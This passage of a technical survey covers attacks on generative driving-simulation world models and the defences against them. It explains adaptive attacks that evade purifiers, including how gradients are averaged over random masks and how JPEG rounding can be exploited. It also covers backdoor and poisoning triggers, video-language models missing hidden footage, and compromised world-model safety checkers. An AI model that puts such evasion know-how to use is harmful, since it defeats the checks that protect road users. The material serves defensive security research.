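On CogVideoX, each filter recovered between 56% and 60% of the lost score. On LTX-Video, only ADVClean helped, recovering about half, and compression made the videos worse. It is hard to tell why, because there are no scores for original photographs put through the same filters. LTX-Video may produce worse videos from any compressed image, in which case compression could have removed much of the perturbation and still lowered the quality.

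After compression, the faults that remained on CogVideoX were more often collapsing shapes and abnormal motion than visible noise. These faults could be worse than noise for a driving simulator, because a reviewer would notice noise but might miss a car that moves wrongly in a clean picture.

Cropping has another drawback for driving. Keeping 80% of the width and height discards 36% of the picture, including edges where other vehicles come into view. Stretching the rest back to full size makes everything 25% larger, so a car 25 metres away appears to be 20 metres away. The map drawings and 3D boxes would no longer line up with the image unless the developer also changed the camera calibration. Compression avoids these problems, and it removed most of BadWorld's effect on general world models.

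### Attacks that anticipate the defence

The *Anti-Prompt* tests used a perturbation computed without regard to the filters. An attacker who expects a filter can include it in the calculation, which is called an adaptive attack. For an input x and a perturbation δ, the attacker minimises L(P(x + δ)) instead of L(x + δ), where P is the filter and L is the attacker's loss.

Randomness and rounding in purifiers both hinder gradient-based attacks, but attackers have a standard way around each. Many purifiers use random noise or masks, so a perturbation that survives one draw may fail on the next. The attacker averages the gradient over several draws to find a perturbation that survives most of them. Other purifiers, such as JPEG compression, round numbers off, which leaves no useful gradient. The attacker then runs the real filter but computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of it.

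Rounding can even help an attacker who plans for it. JPEG describes each small block of an image by a set of numbers and rounds each number to the nearest multiple of some step. If the step is 10, JPEG stores 23 as 20. An attack that raises the 23 to 24 has no effect, because JPEG still stores 20, but one that raises it to 26 makes JPEG store 30, so compression turns a change of 3 into a change of 10.

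A purifier's high score against an attack that ignores it is little evidence that it will stop an attacker who has studied it, as the DiffHammer column in the table of purifiers shows. DiffPure repaired 72.5% or 78% of the clips when PGD ignored it, but only 8.5% or 12% when DiffHammer took it into account. The best version of FMVP fell from 83.5% to 32%, which is clearly better than DiffPure, but the attack still succeeded on about two-thirds of the clips. Even 32% may be too optimistic, because DiffHammer was designed for diffusion-based purifiers, and an attack designed around FMVP's masks might do better.

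World models for robots show the same pattern. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested Dreamer agents, which control simulated robots by predicting compressed states. These agents are unrelated to DriveDreamer and don't use diffusion. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered part of the performance lost to ordinary attacks, but much less of it under adaptive ones. Adding random noise lost the least of its benefit under adaptive attacks, but only because it had recovered so little under ordinary ones. The filters helped most in a task where a robot slides a plate and least in one where it balances a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smoothing blurs the thin pole, whose angle the controller needs precisely.

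They also found that these agents recover well if clean images keep arriving. On four of the tasks, one agent's average score was 0.58 when the attack altered every frame and 0.94 when it altered every fourth, where 1 is roughly perfect performance. A video generator that starts from a single image has no later clean images to correct the error if the purifier misses the perturbation.

An adaptive attack on a purified starting image would take more computation than BadWorld, but probably not a prohibitive amount. If the attacker averaged over five random masks in each of BadWorld's 300 updates and FMVP took ten steps, the attack would need 15,000 additional passes through the purifier, plus the matching gradient computations. The attacker would also need to know which purifier the developer uses. A dashcam owner might not know, but an employee or a supplier could, and a public purifier would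 be easy to guess.

### Attacks with nothing to clean away

Wang and colleagues point out that filters and purifiers rely on the perturbation being fine-grained, confined to a small area or otherwise unlike a natural image. They designed MIRAGE, their attack on a network that builds road maps, to violate that assumption. It uses a driving-scene generator to create shadows and wet patches that already look like the natural images a purifier is meant to restore. This probably explains why a median filter worked less well against them than against pixel noise.

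Zhu, Song and colleagues tested five attacks on video language models in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (September 2026). None uses small perturbations. These models process only some frames of a long video, 32 in this study. Three attacks hide violent, criminal or pornographic footage where the model is unlikely to sample it. The other two put the footage in every frame, as an inset or a transparent overlay that a person would notice at once but the model fails to detect.

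The study tested eleven defences, including DiffPure, with five models, five attacks and three kinds of content, for a total of 825 combinations of 100 videos each. Every video had already fooled the undefended model, so any detection was a gain. None of the defences gave reliable protection. In most combinations, the models still detected the footage in fewer than 10% of the videos, and often in none. The choice of defence explained only 3.1% of the variation in the results, compared with 25.4% for the choice of model. More than half came from interactions between the factors, so a defence may matter more in particular combinations than 3.1% suggests.

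Part of this failure is unsurprising, since a filter can't be expected to find frames that the model never sampled. The inset and overlay attacks are more informative because the filter received the evidence and the model discarded it later. An edited box file or a poisoned training clip creates a similar difficulty in driving, because the false content is an ordinary vehicle or stretch of empty road, with nothing that a purifier is designed to remove.

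One of the eleven defences, VideoPure, cleans all the frames together, using the motion between neighbouring frames as a guide. It did no better than the others, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the gaps between sampled frames. This kind of purifier would have no neighbouring frames to compare if a driving model started from one image, so it would suit DriveDreamer-2 better when that model works from the front camera's video.

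### Training the denoising network to absorb disturbances

A developer can also change the model through adversarial training, which means computing perturbations during training and teaching the network to handle them. Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, adapted this method, long used for classifiers, to the denoising network. They tested it on models that generate small images, not video.

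A classifier should give the same answer whether or not someone has disturbed its input. Copying this rule to a diffusion model fails, and one denoising step shows why. Suppose that a disturbance δ has joined the noise, so that the state is x′ₜ = xₜ + √(1 − aₜ) · δ. The sampler estimates the clean image as

x̂₀ = (x′ₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ê′) / √aₜ

If the noise prediction ê′ is the same as it would have been without the disturbance, the sampler doesn't subtract δ, which stays in the estimated image. If ê′ equals ê + δ, the disturbance cancels exactly. The network should therefore change its prediction by the same amount as the disturbance. Briglia and colleagues add this requirement to the usual training loss:

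‖ê(xₜ) − e‖² + λₜ · ‖ê(x′ₜ) − (ê(xₜ) + δ)‖²

The first term is ordinary diffusion training, and λₜ sets the weight of the second. The method chooses δ by starting from a random disturbance and taking one gradient step in the direction that most changes the noise prediction. Training with the classifier's rule instead gave an FID of 356.9 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, compared with 7.2 for an ordinary model.

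They then attacked the models during sampling by shifting the state xₜ away from its normal course. The attack on DriveDreamer changes the noise prediction, which also shifts the next state, so this is the borrowed test most similar to it. The table gives the FID under an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and averages over five random draws of noise.

| Steps attacked, out of 1,000 | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
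|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 28.7 |
| 250 | 57.6 | 25.9 |
| 500 | 132.7 | 61.2 |
| 750 | 196.0 | 100.2 |
| 1,000 | 248.6 | 132.6 |

The attacks were white-box, so this is a fairer test than one that ignores the defence. Hardening roughly halved the FID at each level of attack, and the hardened model still produced recognisable images when half the steps were attacked. Oddly, it scored slightly better with 250 steps attacked than with none. The perturbation may have restored some fine detail that training had smoothed away, or the two tests may have used different settings.

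FID barely changes when a green light turns red, so these results don't show whether hardening would stop a targeted change of content. No training can remove the advantage of an attacker who controls the sampler, because they can alter the noise prediction after every step, including the last, when the network makes no further prediction that could correct the damage.

The hardened model takes about 2.5 times as long to train, though it generates images at the normal speed. Even without an attack, its image quality is much worse. FID rose four- to sixfold, from 7.2 to 28.7 on CIFAR-10, from 3.5 to 19.8 on faces and from 9.9 to 57.1 on bedrooms, though Briglia and colleagues call the increase slight. They found that the images looked smoother, with less background clutter. In a street scene, that could mean losing road signs and distant pedestrians.

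Random disturbances take less computation to train with than computed ones, but they protected less well. When 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images contained added noise, the FID was 79.2 with random disturbances, 24.7 with computed ones and 58.1 for an ordinary model. The tolerance of noisy data gained from computed disturbances may not protect against the poisoning in *BadDreamer*, which uses clean footage with a false sequence of events.

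In toy experiments, the hardened models also ignored scattered examples that lay far from the rest of the data. Driving data contains rare events, such as a child running into the road, and these are the events developers most want a world model to generate. Nobody seems to have tested whether hardening makes a driving model worse at generating them. Briglia and colleagues leave fine-tuning larger models to future work.

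### Training with part of the scene outside the model's control

In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) studied a weakness that can cause failures without an attack. They used TrafficBots V1.5, a model that predicts the paths of road users but doesn't generate video. In training, the model controls everyone in the scene, so it can learn to rely on their cooperation. In one test scene, it predicted that a car would drive through a junction with another car following. When the researchers made the first car follow its recorded path instead, that car stopped for a yellow light and the car behind ran into it.

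They measured how often this happens by comparing the realism of each scene when the model controlled the test car and when the car followed its recorded path. They counted the model as confused if realism fell by more than 0.05, which happened in 16.7% of scenes. Their remedy, control dropout, gives each road user a 10% chance during training of following its recorded path instead of the model's prediction. This cut the confusion rate to 7.2%, while the overall realism score dropped only from 0.662 to 0.655. Another model, SMART, was confused in just 0.6% of scenes without control dropout, because it never controlled the whole scene during training.

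The same approach might limit the knock-on effects of an attack on a driving model. If an attacker altered the path of an oncoming car, the other traffic would be more likely to brake or steer around it. But the oncoming car would still be in the wrong place, and the other cars' sensible reactions would make the false scene more convincing. The uncontrolled cars in this experiment also followed paths that people had driven, so the results don't show how well the approach would handle paths computed to cause trouble.

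### Which entry points these defences reach

Purification is most useful on the starting image, because an attacker is most likely to hide a faint pattern there. It cannot stop an attack on the sampler, which changes the noise prediction after the model has processed its inputs. Against a poisoned model, it would help only if the trigger were a faint pattern. A good purifier would preserve a trigger that is a normal object, such as a delivery rider in yellow.

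Map and box files are harder to clean because their fine details carry meaning. If a map drawing shows a lane line one pixel wide, a three-by-three median filter will erase it, since the line fills only three of the nine pixels. Smoothing the path of a box may weaken the event that the developer wants to test while letting an attack through. If a pedestrian steps one metre into the road and back after half a second, averaging each position over one second cuts the step to half a metre. But at 12 frames per second, the same averaging barely changes an attack that moves an oncoming car sideways by a steady 5 centimetres per frame, because it preserves steady drift.

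Hardening the network could help against disturbances from several entry points, since any of them may shift the latent. But the network has to respond to its conditions, and it cannot distinguish an engineer's changes to a box or prompt from an attacker's. Rewriting a prompt before use is the nearest equivalent to purification, and in HunyuanVideo this weakened the effect of inserted words but did not remove it. If an attacker changes "cuts in" to "merges", the new prompt is still good English, and only a comparison with the engineer's original request would reveal the change.

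## Defences that check the video and protect the pipeline

Guo and colleagues end their paper on the DriveDreamer attack by proposing a checker for generated driving video. It would assess clips on perception, time, physics and compliance with driving policy, as well as image quality. They haven't built it, but one of their examples shows why checking image quality isn't enough. In a daytime street scene, the attack changed the speed of a target car, and in the last frame the car was gone. A checker that looked at each frame separately could pass every frame, while a program that tracked the car between frames would detect the disappearance.

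### Tools that already do part of the job

Several recent benchmarks test driving world models on more than realism. *VehDyn* (2026), which is itself a benchmark of vehicle dynamics, describes three of them. ACT-Bench measures whether the simulated car went where the developer told it to go. It recovers the car's path by tracking how the scene shifts between frames, then compares each recovered position p̂ₜ with the commanded position pₜ:

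average error = (1/T) · Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

final error = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

If an attack pushed the car sideways by 5 centimetres per frame for 36 frames, the final error would be 1.8 metres and the average error 0.93 metres. That should stand out from ordinary inaccuracy, which was about 0.3 metres when Kästingschäfer and colleagues shifted the route of an unattacked model.

DrivingGen adds a measure of how smoothly the car's speed and acceleration change. In a video with 12 frames per second, a jump from 10 to 14 metres per second between consecutive frames implies an acceleration of 48 m/s², about five times that of gravity and more than any ordinary car can reach. A gently bent path like those in CtrlAttack would pass, because the attack keeps the motion smooth.

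What-If World changes one physical variable in the prompt and tests whether the video changes correctly. A developer could use the same method to look for a backdoor, for example by changing only the colour of a rider's clothes. In *BadDreamer*'s poisoned model, riders in yellow vanished far more often than riders in blue, so the test would show a clear difference, but only if the developer thought to try yellow.

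CrashTwin, the benchmark in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026), checks whether generated collisions conserve momentum and energy, and whether the vehicles keep a plausible structure. Suppose a car moving at 10 metres per second hits an identical stationary car, and both then move off at 8 metres per second. Total momentum has risen by 60% and kinetic energy by 28%, which is impossible unless something else pushed the cars. The test only works on collisions, so it can't detect an attack that makes the other car slow down in time to avoid one.

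Clean video often fails such tests too. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared driving models on five aspects, including physical plausibility and how well other software performs on the video. No model did best on all five, and those with convincing textures often violated physics. A checker that rejects every physical error would therefore reject many clips that nobody has attacked.

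Automatic judges have limits too, since vision-language models can miss gradual changes, as Guo and colleagues suspect GPT-5 did. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) uses such models to score the physical plausibility of 150 clips from each test set.

These benchmarks score a model by averaging over many clips, but a checker must accept or reject each clip. According to *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, no existing benchmark measures a world model's predictions under attack. The tools therefore have no known detection rate for attacked driving video, so a developer would have to measure it.

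### Comparing the video with the request

If the model receives a map and 3D boxes, the developer has a more direct test, because the request records much of what the video should show:

1. Run an object detector on every frame. The detector should have learned from real footage only, since one trained on this generator's output may have learned its faults.
2. Project the supplied boxes onto the image, leaving out objects that are hidden or too small to see.
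3. Match each remaining box with a detection of the same category. A common rule is that the area the two rectangles share must be at least half of the total area they cover.
4. Flag any box that has no match for several frames in a row, and any detected object that has no box.
5. Do the same for lane markings and crossings, using a network that builds a map from camera images.

The check needs several frames because detectors make mistakes. If a detector missed each visible car 10% of the time, it would miss at least one car in a ten-car frame with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so a single-frame rule would flag most clean frames. Requiring four misses in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm for any one car to 1 in 10,000 if the mistakes were independent. The real chance is higher, because a detector that misses a dark car at night will probably miss it again in the next frame.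 A four-frame rule would also miss the car that disappeared only in the last frame of Guo and colleagues' example.

Several of their other altered clips should be easier to catch. A truck in place of a bus would not match the category on DriveDreamer's box, and a missing pedestrian crossing would not match its map. A frozen van would also be detectable, because its box would keep moving. A red light that should be green would go undetected, since neither the map nor the boxes record the light's colour.

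The comparison also fails when someone has altered the boxes and the model has drawn them faithfully. If a supplier deletes a pedestrian's box, the model draws an empty road and the detector finds no pedestrian, so the video matches the altered boxes. An insider who deletes the box in the server's memory is easier to catch if the checker reads the original request from storage that the simulation server can't change. The checker can then detect that a pedestrian in the request is missing from the video.

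When DriveDreamer itself predicts the future map and boxes, those predictions can't serve as an independent reference for checking the video, because an error in them would also appear in the video. Models such as Vista can run without boxes, which leaves even less to check the video against.

### How many of the alarms would be false

Suppose a developer generates 10,000 clips, of which an attacker has altered 100, and a checker flags 30% of the attacked clips and 5% of the clean ones. All of these figures are assumed. The checker then produces

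true alarms = 0.30 · 100 = 30

false alarms = 0.05 · 9,900 = 495

Only 30 of the 525 flagged clips (5.7%) were attacked. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flagged clip would need 17.5 hours to check them all, and might not recognise the attacked ones. The checker also accepted 9,475 clips, 70 of them attacked, so screening reduced the share of attacked clips only from 1% to 0.74%.

Adding a second checker with the same rates and independent errors doesn't solve the problem. If the developer investigates clips that either checker flags, true alarms rise to 51, but false alarms rise to about 965. If both checkers must flag a clip, false alarms fall to about 25, but only 9 attacked clips are caught. Lowering a single checker's false-alarm rate would help more. At a rate of 0.5%, 30 of about 80 alarms would be genuine.

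Counting alarms by source can reveal tampering that individual alarms don't. If 200 clips use maps from one supplier and all the clips are clean, the checker should flag about 10, and seldom more than 16. If the supplier had tampered with half of them, it should flag about 35. If the supplier had tampered with only 20, it should flag about 15, which could easily happen by chance even if all were clean.

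The developer should also keep the checker private. An attacker with a copy could test each altered clip and discard any that the checker flags. At a detection rate of 30%, the attacker would need only about 1.4 attempts on average for each clip that passes.

### When the checker is itself a world model

A developer could also use a second world model to predict what should happen and reject any generated clip that doesn't match the prediction. The lifecycle survey warns that a compromised world model used as a safety checker can give false assurance. In its example, a robot proposes to move towards an object, and a safety model simulates the next three seconds before allowing it. A sticker near a glass door causes the safety model to predict a clear path and approve a movement into the door, without the attacker having to fool the robot's main controller.

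The survey describes attacks that corrupt such a checker's view of the scene, its learned dynamics, the rules it applies, or its estimate of its own uncertainty. Corrupted dynamics are a particular concern for driving developers because a simulator and its checker may share weights. If a company downloaded a poisoned model and fine-tuned both from it, both might leave out the same rider and predict a clear road. The survey therefore calls for a monitor independent of the safety model, which in practice would mean different weights and, as far as possible, different training data.

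The survey also proposes measuring the share of a checker's approved actions that turn out to be unsafe. For example, if a checker approved 1,000 manoeuvres and 12 of them ended unsafely when repeated on a test track, the rate would be 1.2%. To calculate it, a developer must record the predicted risk, the checker's decision and the real outcome for every manoeuvre. According to the survey, no public benchmark provides such paired records.

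### Signatures, seeds and regenerated clips

A checker can't easily distinguish an attack from one of the model's own mistakes, but records of how the model produced the video can help. The simplest protection is a digital signature. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the weights file, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key. Each simulation server verifies the signature before loading the file. The same method works for the code, the maps and the boxes.

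A signature reveals a swapped file, but it doesn't prove that the file was sound when somebody signed it. It also doesn't cover changes made in memory after the program starts. The attack on DriveDreamer leaves the weights untouched, so their signature would still be valid.

Regenerating a clip and comparing it with the original can reveal this kind of tampering. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the conditions determine the video. Another machine can reproduce the clip if the developer records the random seed, every condition, the prompt after any rewriting, the sampler settings, and the versions of the weights and code. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the developer also has to record the seed for those draws. For a closed-loop run, the developer also has to record and replay the path that the driving software chose after each chunk.

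The developer should choose the clips to check at random after the server has finished them, so that an attacker can't know which ones to leave alone. A separate machine, run by different staff, then regenerates them from the signed files. The two copies may differ slightly because graphics cards can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. These differences may grow during denoising. Using the same type of card and the same settings would keep them small, and running clean clips on two trusted machines first would show how large they normally are.

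Regenerating a random 300 of the 10,000 clips in the screening example would add 3% to the computation. If 100 clips were attacked, the chance of including at least one would be about 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If only one was attacked, the chance would be 3%, so a developer should also regenerate every clip that supports an important safety claim. Regenerating the 525 flagged clips would also be useful, because if the tampering took place during sampling, the 30 attacked clips among them should differ from their new copies and the 495 false alarms should match theirs.

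Regenerating the video on a second machine fails against poisoned weights because that machine loads the same weights. Given the same footage of a yellow rider, it leaves him out again. A match shows only that the server generated the video from the recorded model and inputs, which can include a poisoned model, a perturbed starting image or an edited box file.

To protect the pipeline, the developer needs provenance, a record of where each file came from and who changed it. The survey recommends it for videos, maps, captions, simulator assets and generated clips. It adds that checks of training data must examine whole sequences, because the poison may lie in the transition between frames that look normal. If a car's cameras signed their recordings, the developer could cut the training windows from the signed originals instead of accepting finished windows from a contractor. This would keep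 out the rider in *BadDreamer*, whom the attacker edited in after filming. Signing would not help with unsigned footage from the internet, or with an event that someone staged in front of the camera.

The table gives the likely result of each measure. It follows from how the attacks work, not from tests.

| Attack | Comparison with the request | Regeneration | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction changed in memory | Catches wrong objects or lanes | Catches it | Miss it |
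| Boxes changed in memory | Catches it if the saved request is intact | Catches it | Miss it |
| Weights swapped on the server | Catches wrong objects or lanes | Catches it if the second machine has the originals | Catch it |
| Box file changed by its supplier | Misses it | Misses it | Catch only changes after signing |
| Starting image perturbed | Catches wrong objects or lanes | Misses it | Catch only changes after signing |
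| Training data poisoned | Catches a missing rider who has a box | Misses it | Catch only changes after signing |

The survey also advises keeping simulator output, driving logs and human corrections separate from trusted validation recordings before using any of them to update a model. Otherwise a false clip could end up in the data the developer uses to evaluate the next version.

### What the rules ask of a simulator

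On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems are safe through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their virtual tools must meet "strict credibility criteria".

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two sets of rules with different legal force. The UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, and the EU, Japan and South Korea are likely to do so. The Global Technical Regulation, No. 26 according to Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), is a template for national rules. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety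 regulator NHTSA, confirms that each country may incorporate all or part of it.

The binding version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July and will treat it as adopted after six months unless enough countries object. It therefore can't be adopted before late January 2027, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Their text on EUR-Lex provides for criteria to assess results from virtual toolchains (the programs and models that make up a simulator). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended those rules in March.

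London, an engineer at the simulator company rFpro, which benefits from demand for validated simulation, describes the draft global rules in more detail in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. Under the draft, a manufacturer must document its simulator's assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The simulator's quality should be in proportion to the risk, and there is no fixed level of realism. A proposed amendment from June 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain.

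These duties are easier to meet with a conventional simulator. London reports that rFpro validated its lighting, fog and cloud models against theoretical data. A diffusion model has no separate fog component to validate, so its developer has to compare finished videos with reality. Error estimates from clean videos would also be of little use for judging an attacked video.

Neither London's account nor Inside Global Tech's mentions generative models or deliberate tampering with a simulator. Inside Global Tech lists cybersecurity among the requirements for the driving system itself. Both accounts only outline drafts, so they don't settle how an authority would apply the final text. A general duty to show that a simulator is credible could well extend to its security. London says the draft requires a traceable chain of evidence from simulation to safety claim, and signed files and recorded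 seeds would help provide one.

More specific guidance may follow. A new UN working group on automated driving is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes end-to-end systems, in which a learned model turns camera images into driving decisions. According to the same site, another UN group plans to submit a reference document on AI in June 2027.

Independent assessors might not catch a compromised simulator either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the draft UN Regulation in April 2026 that would allow virtual confirmatory tests within the toolchain's scope and capability. An assessor who used the manufacturer's compromised simulator for these tests could repeat the original error.

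### What track and road tests add

On a test track, a real car has to brake for a dummy pedestrian, and no change to a video generator can remove the dummy. The developer can also compare the result with the simulation. But track tests are slow, so they cover few scenarios. If an attacker has altered 1% of a large set of simulated scenarios, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including an altered one. It makes more sense to repeat the scenarios on which the safety case depends most.

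Track tests may also miss a backdoor in the car's own software if nobody reproduces the trigger. For example, a dummy dressed in blue would be a poor test for a fault that mainly affects riders in yellow. If the poisoned model is only in the simulator, the dummy's colour matters less, because a track test would reveal an ordinary failure to yield to riders whatever they wore.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that true validation requires real-world deployment, because only continuous physical interaction exposes a model to dynamics that nobody modelled. But dangerous events are rare, so even long road tests can miss faults. If a fault appears on average once per million kilometres, and each kilometre carries the same risk, the chance that it never appears in 700,000 kilometres, roughly the length of Baidu's road tests, is e^(−0.7), or about 50%. A fault that appears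 once per 100,000 kilometres would almost certainly appear over that distance.

The UN rules therefore also require manufacturers to monitor their cars after deployment and report significant safety events. Comparing those events with the simulator's predictions could expose a compromised simulator that had passed every earlier check, but by then the cars would already be on public roads.
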